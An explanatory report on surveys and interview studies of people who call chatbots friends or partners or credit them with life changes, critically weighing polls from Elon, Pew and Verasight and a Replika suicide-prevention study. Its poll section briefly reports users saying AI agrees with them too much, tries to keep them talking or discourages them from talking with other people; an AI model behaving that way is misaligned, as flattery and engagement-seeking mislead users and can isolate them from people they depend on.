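# Users who attribute relationships or major life changes to AI chatbots: evidence from surveys and qualitative studies

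## What it means to credit a chatbot with a relationship or a life change

Some people talk to AI chatbots about their day, their worries or their marriage, and a number of them come to call the chatbot a friend, a confidant or a partner. Others credit a chatbot with a change in their lives. They say that it gave them confidence, or that it led them to end therapy, withdraw from friends or leave a partner. Researchers now collect such statements from polls, interviews and online forums, but it is much harder to work out how far these accounts can show what the chatbot did to a person's relationships with other people.

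### Companion apps and general assistants

A companion app is a chatbot product built for social or romantic conversation, such as Replika or Character.AI. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) includes friendship, mentorship, family and romance in its definition of the companionship these apps offer. A general assistant is a chatbot for any task, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The two increasingly run on the same kind of software, according to *A Life of Its Own* (2026), but companion apps have a relational purpose and settings that serve it. For instance, a Replika user can design an avatar, name it and specify whether it is a friend or a romantic partner.

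Users do not always use a chatbot for its marketed purpose. Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Companionship*, surveyed and interviewed heavy users of ChatGPT and Replika, and found people who used Replika as a writing assistant and ChatGPT as an emotional confidant. In earlier studies that they cite, around a fifth of ChatGPT users and around a tenth of Replika users crossed over in this way.

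So a study of companion apps alone will probably miss a lot of the people in question. A poll of American adults in May 2026, which Elon University published as the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), looked at people who had used AI for at least one social or personal purpose in the past six months. Of these, 83% had used ChatGPT and only 8% Character.AI. (The poll's list of purposes is generous, and amusing oneself is on it, so the 83% are by no means all confiding in ChatGPT.)

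### From ELIZA to ChatGPT

People confided in chatbots long before chatbots could converse well. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote the first one and described how it worked in *ELIZA* (1966). The program searched each typed sentence for a keyword, split the sentence around it and put the pieces into a stock reply. For example, a rule could match "you" and "me" in "It seems that you hate me", keep the words between them, and produce "What makes you think I hate you". When the program found no keyword, it printed an empty remark or returned to something said earlier.

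Weizenbaum had ELIZA imitate a psychotherapist because a therapist can ask about ordinary things without seeming ignorant. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist replies "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the question has some purpose, not that the therapist has never heard of boats. People made the same allowance for ELIZA, which maintained their sense that someone was listening. Weizenbaum wrote that the knowledge and insight they found in the program were "the speaker's contribution to the conversation".

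Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on the program for a long time. In his 1967 account, reproduced in *Weizenbaum's secretary*, she knew perfectly well that it was a machine, but after typing a few sentences she asked him to leave the room. IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot* reports that users still felt a sense of intimacy after he explained that the program understood nothing.

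Attributing human qualities, such as feelings or intentions, to a chatbot is called anthropomorphism. People's responses to ELIZA suggest that even a very simple program can prompt it, and that it persists when people know the program lacks these qualities. The same is true of modern apps. The review *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* (Smith, Bradbury and Karney, 2025) describes Replika users who feel cared for even though they know the program cannot care for them.

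Eugenia Kuyda began coding the chatbot that became Replika to replace her best friend, who died in a car accident in 2015 (Rödder, 2026, *AI Can't Replace a Therapist, But Millions Use It Like One*). Her company, Luka, released the app in November 2017, and stories of changed lives accompanied it from the start. In The Daily Beast's *You'll Never Be Alone Again With This One Weird Chatbot Trick*, Kuyda quoted anonymous early testers who had thought of suicide and wrote that "after conversations with my Replika I changed my mind". This may well be true, but nobody can trace the testers, and their words were passed on by the founder of the company that makes the app. Luka's website for Replika now reports more than 42 million users and describes the app as "designed to complement real-life relationships, not replace them", which readers can easily mistake for aTclaim about the app's effects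 rather than its purpose.

Imitators followed, and the number of active companion apps rose from 16 in 2022 to 337 in July 2025, according to a count cited in *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026). OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and people began to use it for companionship too. Lee, Bo and colleagues note in *Large Language Lovers* (2026) that general assistants are now gaining on role-play apps as a source of companionship. They studied the Reddit forum r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, which has over 75,000 members and where the AI partner is usually ChatGPT.

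### A label, a feeling and a change

A user can say "It's my friend", "I feel less alone" and "it made me end therapy" about a chatbot all at once, and surveys sometimes report these claims on the same page, but each requires different evidence.

A user who says of a chatbot "It's my friend" is choosing a relationship label. Asking users is enough to learn which labels they choose, but whether the label fits depends partly on what friendship is. Smith and colleagues use a standard from their own field, under which two parties have a close relationship when they influence each other in strong, diverse, frequent and long-lasting ways. Conversations with a chatbot can be frequent, and some people keep them up for years. But the standard also requires mutual influence, and while a chatbot can change a user's habits and moods, the user changes little about the chatbot beyond the wording of its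 replies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the question as contested. This section does not need to settle it, because a person can gain or lose human friends because of a chatbot whether or not the chatbot counts as a friend.

"I feel less alone" is a self-report, a measure based on what people say about themselves, and there are few other ways to measure feelings. It helps to ask people the same question before and after they use a chatbot, instead of relying on their memory. The wording of the question also matters. In the Elon poll, 38% agreed that they "sometimes chat with AI just to feel less alone", which describes why they chatted but not whether they felt less alone as a result.

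The labels people give AI are also a poor guide to how they feel about it. In the same poll, 31% considered their AI a friend, but 36% felt emotionally connected to at least one AI tool. The Imagining the Digital Future Center's *From the 2026 survey* (2026), which collects the written answers, includes two respondents who would both be classed as seeing AI as a tool. One called AI "just a technology product" but said they relied on it for their social needs because poor health kept them isolated. The other used it to vent suicidal feelings but felt no relationship with it.

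An attributed change is a change in a person's life that the person says a chatbot caused, as in "It made me end therapy." In *The Arc of Artificial Romance*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed a 24-year-old man who had stopped both his anxiety medication and his therapy during a romantic relationship with ChatGPT. He gave the chatbot the credit and said his anxiety was much better. Pharmacy and clinic records could confirm that he stopped both treatments. He is a good witness to his own anxiety, though scores from before and after would be better evidence. His claim that the chatbot caused these changes is harder to check, because it depends on how his year would have gone without it, which no one observed. Chen and Hiniker warn against reading the impacts their participants described as causal effects.

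### The man with the new friends

In an invented example, a man starts talking to a chatbot in the evenings the week his girlfriend leaves him. Two months later he has new friends, and he credits the chatbot for them.

A chatbot's relational effect is the difference it makes to a person's relationships with other people, compared with the same person's life without it. That life without the chatbot is the counterfactual. Suppose a man who uses a chatbot makes four friends and would otherwise have made three. The effect, counted in friends, is one. If he would otherwise have made five, the effect is minus one. His gratitude to the chatbot could be just as sincere in both cases, because he has no way of noticing the friends he would have made without it.

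To agree with him, one would want to know at least the following:

- How many friends he had before, from something written down at the time. A breakup can also cost a man friends, and some of the "new" ones may be old ones who came back.
- Whether he met these people before or after he began using the chatbot.
- What else happened in those two months. He may have joined a club or changed jobs, or simply had his evenings free again.
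- What he and the chatbot talked about, and whether he acted on any of it. A chatbot that urged him to accept an invitation has a better claim than one that helped him fall asleep.
- What he would have done with those evenings instead. If he would have rung his sister, the chatbot took the place of a person; if he would have watched television, it did not.
- How other men like him fare two months after a breakup when they have no chatbot.
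- What became of his older friendships, since a relational effect covers those as well.

The last three are the hardest to come by, and no amount of candour on his part will supply them.

Two of the people Chen and Hiniker interviewed resemble the invented man. One, a 20-year-old woman, began talking to a Character.AI chatbot after a breakup, and two months later she too was spending more time with friends. The outward facts are nearly the same as his, but she described cause and effect in the opposite order. She said she no longer needed the chatbot as a distraction because she was enjoying life again, and she deleted it.

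The other, a 21-year-old woman, credited pep talks from her Replika with leading her to make good friends at college, people whom she "otherwise might have felt too awkward to approach". This is her estimate of what would have happened without the chatbot. She also said that she had stopped joining calls with her friends during the months she used it. This fits the social displacement hypothesis, which holds that people give chatbots time and attention they would otherwise give to other people. The chatbot could have both helped her make friends and reduced her contact with friends. Its effect on her relationships would be the sum of the two, which cannot be worked out from her interview.

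### Ways of finding out

If its sample resembles the population, a one-time survey can show how common a label, a feeling or a claim is, but it has no earlier answers to compare with. Researchers who interview a few people at length can learn what those people mean by "friend" and in what order things happened, as with the two women above, but not how many others have had similar experiences.

A forum analysis collects what users write to one another, often with software that sorts the posts by topic. The posts are unprompted, which is an advantage, but people tend to post what is striking. Lee and colleagues combined an analysis of 41,867 posts and comments with a survey and 13 interviews. Recruiting online and offering payment can attract fake responses. Their survey drew 502 responses, of which the team judged 43 good enough to analyse. Many of the fake ones gave the companion's name as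 "ChatGPT" or "Gemini".

In a chat-log study, researchers read the conversations or have a language model classify them, so the findings don't depend on the user's memory. The logs could show whether the chatbot ever told the man to go out and meet people, but not whether he went.

A follow-up survey questions the same people at least twice, months apart, which provides the baseline that a single survey lacks. It can show that people who used a chatbot heavily in spring had fewer friends by autumn. But something else, such as an illness or a move to a new city, may have caused both the heavy use and the loss of friends.

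A randomised trial assigns people by chance either to use the chatbot or to do something else. With enough participants, the groups start out alike on average, so the second group shows roughly what would have happened to the first had it done the same thing. What the trial can show therefore depends on what the second group does. One experiment in the review by Smith and colleagues compared 15 minutes with a companion chatbot against chatting online with a person, watching videos and doing nothing, so its results bear on whether a chatbot is better than no company. Another gave 981 people different versions of ChatGPT for 28 days. That comparison can show which version does more good or harm, but it is much weaker evidence about how people would fare without a chatbot.

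All of these designs are subject to self-selection, the distortion that arises when people who choose to use a chatbot or join a study differ from those who do not. Smith and colleagues think it may help explain why studies of existing users have mostly reached positive conclusions about connection and support, while studies that give a chatbot to people who never asked for one tend to find that they soon lose interest. Both findings may be right for the people studied. The man in the example sought out a chatbot in the worst week of his year, so he could learn little from a trial with contented volunteers. A trial among recently separated men would be more relevant. It could show whether such men make more or fewer friends on average with a chatbot. Whether the chatbot had that effect on him would still be a guess, though a far better informed one than his own.

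## National surveys of friendship, confiding and romance with chatbots

National surveys differ widely on how many people have a chatbot as a friend or partner. Published estimates of romance with chatbots range from about 1% of Americans under 40 to 28% of all American adults. Much of that difference probably comes from whom the pollsters surveyed and how they worded their questions.

### Who counts as an AI companion user

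The Elon University poll of May 2026 covers labels and feelings in the most detail. YouGov ran it online for the Imagining the Digital Future Center, interviewing 4,268 adult internet users and keeping 4,031 of them to match American adults on gender, age, race and education. All 4,031 answered screening questions about whether they used AI chatbots and for what purposes. The full questionnaire went only to the 1,000 who used one at least a few times a year and had done so for a social or personal purpose in the previous six months. After weighting, they represent 27% of adult internet users. The pollsters call them "AI companion users", although few of them use companion apps.

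Weighting can correct for age or education, but not for whatever makes people join an online survey panel, and those who join may well be keener on chatbots than other people. The poll also has no comparison group, because the 3,031 people who failed the screening answered no further questions. For example, 56% of the users agreed that they often go several days without much social interaction, but the figure for everyone else could be just as high.

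The survey counted anyone who had used AI for at least one of seven social or personal purposes as an AI companion user. This includes someone who once asked ChatGPT for a few limericks and has used it only for work since. Of the 1,000 users, 66% had used AI to entertain themselves, 38% for advice on personal matters such as relationships, 32% to discuss their feelings, 29% to share thoughts and experiences, 20% for companionship when lonely, 17% to roleplay situations they might face and 9% for romantic chat.

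The Imagining the Digital Future Center does not publish how many people qualified for its survey through entertainment alone, but its tables set limits on the figure. It can't be above 62%, because 38% had asked for personal advice. Among people who use AI only a few times a year, the percentages for the other six purposes add up to 56%, so at least 44% of them must have chosen only entertainment. These rare users are just 8% of the sample, though, and the same calculation sets no minimum for more frequent users, because their percentages add up to more than 100%.

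Other answers suggest that the group is fairly large. Asked to describe their relationship with AI, 45% of users chose "just a tool I use like a search engine or calculator", and 38% disagreed that they use it to talk through personal problems or feelings. Perhaps a third of the 1,000 have no personal dealings with AI beyond amusement, but that is a guess. Either way, the Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) overstates the finding when it says in its news release that the whole 27% have "significant emotional or social interactions". The Washington Post, whose staff helped write the questionnaire, was more careful to mention that the category includes people seeking entertainment, in a story that Newsday also ran.

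Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026) covers 5,119 adults surveyed in February 2026. Pew recruits this standing panel by random selection, which gives a better sample than taking volunteers. About half of the adults (49%) used chatbots. Of all adults surveyed, one in ten used a chatbot for emotional support or advice, 4% for companionship, and 25% for fun or entertainment.

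Elon's figures are close to Pew's when calculated on a similar base. In Elon's survey, 32% of the 27% who were users discussed their feelings with AI, or about 9% of adult internet users. By the same calculation, 10% sought personal advice and 5% sought companionship when lonely. The comparison isn't exact, because Pew includes adults who are offline and asks about "ever" using a chatbot, while Elon asks about the past six months. But because the two polls recruit so differently, their agreement is stronger evidence than either poll alone. Roughly one in ten American adults discusses feelings or personal troubles with a chatbot. Elon's 27% is larger partly because it includes people who only want entertainment.

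Older adults are less likely to use chatbots for emotional support or advice. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026), which breaks down the same survey by age, reports that 20% of adults under 30 do so, compared with 13% of those aged 30 to 49, 4% of those aged 50 to 64 and 2% of those 65 and older. Fewer people in every age group use chatbots for companionship, from 7% of the youngest to 1% of the oldest.

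### Three questions about friendship

Asked directly whether they consider AI a friend, 31% of users in the Elon poll said yes, 53% said no and 15% chose "It's more complicated than that". The same people also answered two differently framed questions about friendship, and the results were quite different.

| Question | Answer counted | Share of the 1,000 users | Share of adult internet users |
|---|---|---|---|
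| How would you describe your relationship with AI? | "somewhat like a friend or confidante" | 17% | 5% |
| Do you consider AI to be a friend? | Yes | 31% | 8% |
| "I think of my interactions with AI as a kind of friendship" | Strongly or somewhat agree | 42% | 11% |

The last column multiplies each share by 27%, so the 31% is equivalent to about one in twelve adult internet users, or between 7% and 9% allowing for the poll's margin of error.

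The figures for friendship with ChatGPT differ because the questions were worded differently. In the question that produced 17%, people chose between "friend or confidante" and two other descriptions. One of these, mostly a tool but with some friendly conversations, drew 38%. Without that option, some of those people would presumably have said yes to "friend". The 42% comes from an agree-or-disagree statement, a format that tends to draw agreement whatever the statement is, and "a kind of friendship" is easier to accept than "a friend". None of the three is the true figure. The better estimate is 5% for people who choose the word when other words are offered, and 11% for people who accept it when a pollster suggests it.

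Frequent users and people with few close relationships are much more likely to consider AI a friend. Among daily users, 46% do, compared with 13% of those who use it a few times a year. The figure is 44% among people with at most two close relationships and 23% among those with six or more. This second difference could equally mean that AI friends crowd out human ones or that people who already had few friends turned to AI for company. The poll can't show which came first because it asked everything once, in a single week.

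### Confiding and attachment

In the same poll, 39% of users, or about one in ten adult internet users, said they tell AI things they would not tell other people. Half agreed that they use AI to talk through personal problems or feelings, and 53% agreed that they turn to it for advice on difficult situations with other people. Question format matters here too. When given a checklist of purposes, only 29% of users ticked problems in their personal relationships and 26% ticked problems in their work relationships.

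The pollsters also asked what people tell AI and nobody else, and published a selection of the answers, which range from mild to serious. One person wrote to the Imagining the Digital Future Center about how much they despise their supervisor. A person with bipolar disorder tells a chatbot about suicidal thoughts but keeps them from family, to avoid worrying them, and from a therapist, who might insist on a hospital stay.

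The Imagining the Digital Future Center's main report quotes two answers that show how confiding in AI might affect relationships with other people. One user cries to AI "instead of bothering my husband and my friends and family", which may replace conversations with them. Another asked it how to communicate with a nine-year-old grandson, which may lead to a conversation that would otherwise have gone badly or not happened. A survey question about confiding in AI would not distinguish between these effects, because both users would give the same answer.

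Attachment to AI is common but often mild. If they could no longer talk to AI about personal matters, 24% of users said they would miss it a lot, 40% a bit and 36% not at all. Thirty-eight percent agreed that they would feel a personal loss if they could no longer interact with AI, but that wording also covers people who would miss its practical help, such as with spreadsheets.

Thirty-nine percent of users said AI understands them better than most people do, and 20% said it sometimes seems more reliable or supportive than their friends or family. But when asked whom they would rather have a conversation with, 59% chose friends or family, 27% valued both similarly and 11% chose AI, which is about 3% of adult internet users. "Most people" includes strangers and colleagues, so a person can think AI understands them better than most people do and still prefer to talk to a friend. Among users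 with at most two close relationships, 23% would rather talk to AI, compared with 4% of those with six or more.

### Decisions, and how people feel afterwards

Pollsters asked users whether they had ever used AI to "help you explore" various subjects. 67% had done so for health or lifestyle, 41% for finances, 39% for career or education, 31% for family matters, 30% for legal matters, 26% for spiritual, religious or philosophical beliefs and 11% for voting. Only 12% had done none of these. "Explore" could mean asking how mortgages work or asking whether to sell a house, so these figures don't show how many users consulted AI about a decision. No question covered ending therapy, dropping a friend or leaving a partner because of a chatbot, so the poll doesn't show how often users attribute these more dramatic changes to one.

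Most users in the survey (59%) found AI very or moderately helpful with personal decisions, but only 38% found it so with problems in their romantic or sexual relationships. The Imagining the Digital Future Center takes this to mean that users are less likely to see AI as helpful in romantic matters. Much of the gap arises because the percentages include users who never discuss these subjects with AI. Over a third (37%) never discuss their romantic lives with it, while 16% never discuss personal decisions. Among those who do discuss the subject, about 60% found AI helpful with romance and 70% with decisions, which reduces the gap from 21 points to about 10.

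Then there are the effects that users report on their own feelings. After interacting with AI, 77% often or sometimes feel better, 75% motivated, 73% confident and 65% comforted. On the other side, 28% often or sometimes feel confused, 17% judged, 16% worse and 14% insecure. A separate checklist asked what AI ever seems to do:

- agree with them too much (35%)
- want to keep them talking (27%)
- make them feel less in touch with reality (15%)
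- make them feel lonely (7%)
- discourage them from talking with other people (6%)
- hurt their feelings (4%)

These percentages also describe a selected group, so the 15% who at times feel less in touch with reality are about 4% of adult internet users. That is still millions of people, but the survey question does not distinguish a mild daze after a long session from something closer to delusion.

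The 77% figure is weaker evidence about relationships than it seems. It combines the 25% who often feel better with the 52% who sometimes do. The question also concerns AI in general, and 72% of these users had used it for research. Someone who uses AI to get a formula working will feel better, and probably more confident, without any change in their dealings with other people.

The 6% may understate displacement, because a chatbot can take the place of a friend without discouraging anyone from seeing one. Scott Criqui, a human resources executive near Kansas City, built an AI coach to work through decisions and problems at work. He told the Washington Post, in a story that Newsday ran, that he wondered whether he was using it in place of friends and co-workers. "Am I isolating myself unintentionally?" he asked. He had to remind himself that he could talk to other humans, though he could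 truthfully say that AI had never discouraged him from doing so.

### Less lonely, but perhaps less connected

Other pollsters have asked about loneliness directly, with much less positive results. Verasight's *For many users, AI chatbots don't affect loneliness* (2026) reports a poll of 496 American adults, conducted on 11 May 2026, that asked how interacting with an AI chatbot had affected their sense of loneliness. Of the respondents, 10% said it had made their loneliness better, 5% said it had made it worse, 45% said it had made no change and 40% said they had never interacted with a chatbot.

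Among the 60% of the sample who had used a chatbot (roughly 300 people), 17% reported that their loneliness got better, 75% reported no change and 8% reported that it got worse. That is about 50 people who improved and about 25 who got worse. These percentages were recalculated to exclude people who had never used a chatbot, since they couldn't report an effect.

On the same day, Verasight asked another 504 people how chatbots had affected their sense of social connection. *For many users, AI chatbots don't change their sense of social connection* (2026) reports that 10% answered better and 16% worse, whereas for loneliness more people had answered better than worse. Among chatbot users only, the figures for social connection were 14% better and 22% worse.

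In the loneliness group, 40% said they had never interacted with a chatbot, compared with 26% in the connection group. If Verasight divided its respondents at random, a gap that wide is very unlikely to be due to chance. Some chatbot users who felt that loneliness didn't apply to them may have picked "never" as the closest option to "not applicable". If the true share of users is 74% in both groups, the loneliness figures for users become 14% better and 7% worse, so "better" still outnumbers "worse". The gap is nevertheless a reason not to rely on the exact numbers.

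Pew asked something similar in February, in a survey with about seven times as many chatbot users as either Verasight group. It asked users whether chatbots help or hurt "how happy you are" and "your relationships with other people". The second item is the closest in these polls to a question about effects on relationships.

| Question, chatbot users only | Better or helps | No effect | Worse or hurts |
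|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness (Pew Research Center) | 16% | 74% | 9% |
| Loneliness (Verasight) | 17% | 75% | 8% |
| Relationships with other people (Pew Research Center) | 13% | 72% | 15% |
| Sense of social connection (Verasight) | 14% | 64% | 22% |

The two firms get nearly the same result on feelings, with about twice as many users reporting a good effect as a bad one. That advantage disappears on questions about other people. In Pew's survey the difference between 13% and 15% is too small to mean much, and in Verasight's the difference between 14% and 22% is clearer but is based on about 130 people. Still, it would make sense for answers to the two kinds of question to differ. If the man in the invented example talks to a chatbot on a lonely evening when he would otherwise have phoned his sister, he may well feel less lonely even though he is less connected.

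*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) concludes from Pew's figures that few people see any effect of chatbots on their happiness or relationships. This is accurate for chatbot users as a whole, but only 8% of them turn to a chatbot for companionship, and most of the rest have little reason to expect that looking something up with one would change their relationships. Even if chatbots were doing the 8% a lot of good or harm, the average would barely change. Respondents also have to judge how their lives would have gone without chatbots, and agreement between polls does not make them better at this.

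In the Elon survey, 77% of people who use AI for social or personal purposes feel better after talking to it, while only 17% of users in the Verasight survey are less lonely. This is again partly because the percentages have different bases. Elon's social and personal users make up 27% of adult internet users, so those who feel better are about 21% of adult internet users. Verasight's unadjusted figure is 10% of all adults, so the gap is much smaller on these broader bases.

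Differences between the questions explain much of the remaining gap between the two surveys' results. Elon asked about mood just after a conversation and counted anyone whose mood improved "sometimes". Verasight asked about a lasting condition and offered "no change" as an answer, which Elon did not. A person could feel better after every conversation for a year and still be as lonely at the end of it as at the start. Many people also have no loneliness for a chatbot to relieve. Even in Elon's selected group, only 20% had used AI for companionship when lonely.

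The public judges chatbots more harshly than their users do. Pew Research Center's *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* (2026) reports that Americans think chatbots do more to hurt than to help people who turn to them for loneliness, depression or stress. Among 3,488 adults surveyed in June 2026, 39% said chatbots hurt people who use them for loneliness and 19% said they help, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *Americans skeptical of AI chatbots for mental health support* (2026). Respondents were judging the effects on other people, mostly strangers, so their answers are evidence of chatbots' reputation rather than their effects. That reputation could affect other surveys, because lonely users who know that others disapprove of chatbots may be less willing to tell a pollster that one has helped them, or that they have used one for company at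 all.

### Romance, from 1% to 28%

In the Elon poll, 9% of users had used AI for romantic chat in the past six months, and the same share had used it for sexual chat or roleplay. Users made up 27% of adult internet users, so each figure is a little over 2% of adult internet users. Verasight's *Almost no one has bonded emotionally with an AI chatbot* (2025) reports that 6% of 1,000 adults surveyed in November 2025 had ever felt an "emotional or romantic connection" with a chatbot. The title is odd, because 6% of American adults would be well over ten million people. But the question covered emotional as well as romantic connections, so the 6% includes some people who are merely fond of a chatbot. In May 2026, 8% of adults said they were at least somewhat likely to consider AI as a romantic partner, according to Verasight's *Few Americans would consider AI as a romantic partner* (2026).

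A much higher figure comes from Vantage Point Counseling Services. In its survey of 1,012 American adults, 28% said they had had an "intimate or romantic relationship" with an AI chatbot, according to The Independent's *Nearly a third of Americans have had a ‘romantic relationship’*. More than half (54%) said they had had some sort of relationship with an AI platform, but the options included colleague, personal trainer, therapist, sibling and parent.

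There are good reasons not to believe the 28% figure. Pew found that 49% of adults used chatbots at all and 4% used them for companionship. If Vantage Point were right, the number of people who have had a chatbot romance would be more than half the number who use chatbots today, and most of them would have to have told Pew that they don't use one for companionship. Amazon's Alexa and Apple's Siri ranked third and fourth among the platforms with which people claimed relationships, and it is hard to believe that many of these were romantic. The Independent gives a margin of error of 3 points, but that covers only chance variation in a random sample, not the error from a sample that is unlike the country. The article does not explain how the firm found its respondents.

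Gizmodo's *Is Everyone Really Dating AI Chatbots* compares Vantage Point's 28% with two other surveys. One, by the dating company Match and the Kinsey Institute, found about half as many people with romantic "interactions" as Vantage Point found with relationships. Gizmodo points out that interactions should be more common, because they are a much lower bar. Among Generation Z, the youngest adults in the Match survey, the share was 33%. The other, a Family Studies/YouGov poll of 2,000 adults under 40, found that 1% claimed to have an AI companion and 7% were open to a romantic partnership with one. Flirting with a chatbot once, out of curiosity or as a joke, would count as an interaction but hardly as having a companion. This may explain some of the gap between 33% and 1%, but is unlikely to explain all of it.

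Careless answers could explain some of the rest, since they distort estimates of rare behaviour far more than estimates of common behaviour. Suppose that 5 in every 100 respondents click "yes" to everything to finish the survey and get paid. If the true share of adults with a chatbot romance is 2%, the survey will show about 7%. The same respondents would raise an estimate of chatbot use only from 49% to about 52%. Fake responses are a problem in this field, and they forced Lee and colleagues to discard most of the responses to their survey of people with AI partners.

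A question's wording can inflate a figure even when everyone answers honestly. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American policy group, asked high school students whether they "or someone they know" had had a romantic relationship with AI. Suppose that 1 student in 100 has had one, and that each student would know if any of 20 others had. The chance that none of the 21 has had one is 0.99²¹, or about 81%, so about 19% of students could truthfully answer yes. If one student's AI relationship is well known, the whole class can answer yes. The question can measure how many teenagers have come across AI romances, but not how many have had one themselves.

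For the adult population, the low single-digit estimates deserve the most weight and Vantage Point's 28% very little. The low estimates come from polls that describe their sampling and publish their question wording, and they are consistent with Pew's figure of 4% for companionship of every kind.

Estimates of romantic chatbot use among young adults differ. In *Secret Soulmates*, Willoughby, Carroll and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,431 Americans aged 18 to 30 and found that 15% regularly interact with a chatbot that simulates a romantic partner. Another 20% to 30% had at least tried one. They compare this with a Gallup survey in which 10% of people aged 18 to 28 used a chatbot as a girlfriend or boyfriend at least monthly. The Elon poll implies a rate of a little under 4%, because between 36% and 38% of adults in roughly that age range are users, and 10% of users under 45 engage in romantic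 chat.

The 15% also does not describe young adults in general, because everyone in the sample was seriously dating, engaged or married, as the Institute for Family Studies' *Simulated Soulmates* explains. Single people might use romantic chatbots more, because they have no partner to hide them from, or less, if part of the appeal is escape from a partner. Willoughby and colleagues say that nobody can yet give an exact rate, and 10% to 15% is probably the upper end of what is plausible for regular use.

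The survey's findings about couples are more useful. Among people who regularly used a romantic chatbot, 30% said their partner knew nothing about it, and 69% said it mattered to them that their partner not learn the full extent. Of these users, 68% found it easier to talk about their feelings to the chatbot than to real people, and half wished their partner would behave more like it. Users also reported less stable relationships and poorer communication with their partners than non-users did.

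One of the report's headings presents this as cause and effect: "Secret soulmates decrease the stability of real-life relationships". In the text beneath it, Willoughby and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which way the influence runs, because they questioned everyone only once. A person whose relationship is already failing has more reason to try an AI girlfriend or boyfriend and to keep quiet about it. Both of the institutes that published the report exist partly to promote marriage, and its introduction calls the chatbots' affection "counterfeit". This may help explain why the heading goes beyond the data, though it doesn't make the data wrong.

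## Surveys of people who use companion apps

National polls reach few users of companion apps. The Elon poll, for instance, included only about 80 people who had used Character.AI. To reach more, researchers recruit users directly, through an app's mailing list, a Reddit forum or a website that pays people to fill in surveys. These users make much stronger claims than people in the national samples do, including that a chatbot kept them alive. But most of these surveys cover only current users, so they miss people who quit.

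### Thirty students and Replika

The most cited change that users attribute to a companion app comes from *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (Maples, Cerit and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 1,006 adult students who had used Replika for at least a month. Of these students, 3% said the app had stopped them from attempting suicide. The Stanford team collected the answers in late 2021, a year before ChatGPT came out.

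According to 404 Media's *AI Chatbot Credited With Preventing Suicide. Should It Be?*, the students answered 13 open questions about their lives, their beliefs about Replika and what it did for them. Thirty of them said it had stopped a suicide attempt, although no question asked about this. One called the app "solely responsible for me not taking my own life".

The 30 students brought this up unprompted, which makes their reports more credible than answers to an agree-or-disagree question might have been. But it also means that the 3% isn't really a rate, since other students may have had the same experience and not thought to mention it. The figure also doesn't show how many of the 1,006 had ever been close to a suicide attempt. If 60 had, half of them credited Replika with preventing it, and if 300 had, a tenth did. Applying the 3% to the 42 million users that Luka reports would give over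 1.2 million prevented attempts, but reports from 30 students are too little evidence for that estimate.

People who repeat the finding often change it. The review *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* (2026) gives it as 3% of Replika users reporting "halted suicidal ideation", but the finding was about students, not users in general, and about suicide attempts, not thoughts. Maples said in a podcast interview that her work "actually has proven" that AI companions can halt suicidal thoughts, which a survey with no comparison group can't prove. In another podcast, with Replika's founder Eugenia Kuyda, the host spoke of cutting suicides by "something like 25% or more", a figure that can't be derived from a count of 30 volunteered statements. Both remarks appear in *A reply to Maples et al.'s reply to our reply* (2026), a post on The Luddite, a blog by critics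 of the study.

It is also unclear which part of Replika the students were crediting. In 2021, the app combined a language model with scripted conversations, and clinical psychologists had written the scripted responses to common therapeutic exchanges. When a user typed words associated with suicidal thoughts, the app immediately referred them to a crisis hotline. So when a student said that Replika stopped them, the language model's replies, a psychologist's script or the hotline may have been responsible.

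### What else the students credited to the app

PsyPost's *Can AI offer hope for loneliness and suicide mitigation among students?* lists companionship, therapeutic conversations, positive life changes and suicide prevention as the four kinds of benefit students reported from using Replika. At least one of these was reported by 637 students (63%), according to The Luddite's *Nature's Folly* (2024). Roughly half saw Replika as a friend who would not judge them, and nearly a quarter said it had improved how they acted or thought, according to a Guardian passage reprinted in Human Progress' *Can an AI Friend Make You Less Lonely?* One student was better able to handle stress in a relationship "because of Replika's advice".

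Few students complained. One felt dependent on Replika, two disliked its sexual conversations, and five thought the paid upgrades could make its support unaffordable for some people. But the students had all kept the app for a month or more, so one would expect few complaints.

Almost all of the students reported being lonely, according to 404 Media, but Maples and colleagues could not tell whether loneliness had led them to use Replika. The 30 students who credited Replika with stopping a suicide attempt also reported more depression than the others and saw the app as more human-like and intelligent.

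Students were more likely to say Replika had stimulated their other human relationships than displaced them. Luka now shows new users a screen in the app, reproduced by The Luddite, that reads "Stimulation of other human relationships, not displacement, was reported" and names Stanford University as the source. This wording leaves out the students who did report displacement. Even the original result only compares how often students reported each effect, and doesn't measure what Replika did to their friendships.

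### Conflicts of interest, criticism and a reply

Maples was chief executive of Atypical AI, an AI education company, when the paper came out, but the paper did not disclose this. It also omitted a grant from Stanford's AI institute, which Maples and colleagues disclosed in a correction three weeks later. The grant matters little, but Maples's position matters more because a company that sells AI tutoring to students can benefit from evidence that chatbots are good for students. This is no reason to think that anyone altered the survey answers.

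Julia Zimmerman and Alejandro Ruiz published a critique in the same journal in November 2025. Their main complaint was that the paper did not describe how Luka marketed Replika or how people used it, particularly for romance and sex. In *Dr. Julia Zimmerman Response Featured in npj Mental Health Research*, a notice from her Vermont research group, SOCKS, Zimmerman said that taking "Replika's narrative at face value" made the findings harder to generalise.

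Maples and colleagues replied that they had studied users, not marketing, and that advertisements from after 2021 could not show who was using the app in 2021. They pointed out that their sample was 50% male, 37% female and 13% other, which did not fit the idea that the app's users were mostly lonely young men. They also said that Maples had founded the company only in 2023 and that it had no financial connection to the research.

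The point about later advertisements is fair, but it doesn't answer the criticism. Replika told users on Twitter in December 2020 that a romantic relationship with the chatbot required the paid version, so romance was part of the product well before the survey. The 30 statements could still be true, since a person can use an app for erotic role play and also be suicidal. The Luddite suggests that some of the 30 may have been joking, but concedes that this is a guess. The app's romantic features do affect who the findings apply to. A university that gave Replika to lonely students would be giving it to many who had never wanted an AI girlfriend or boyfriend, and they might get nothing from it.

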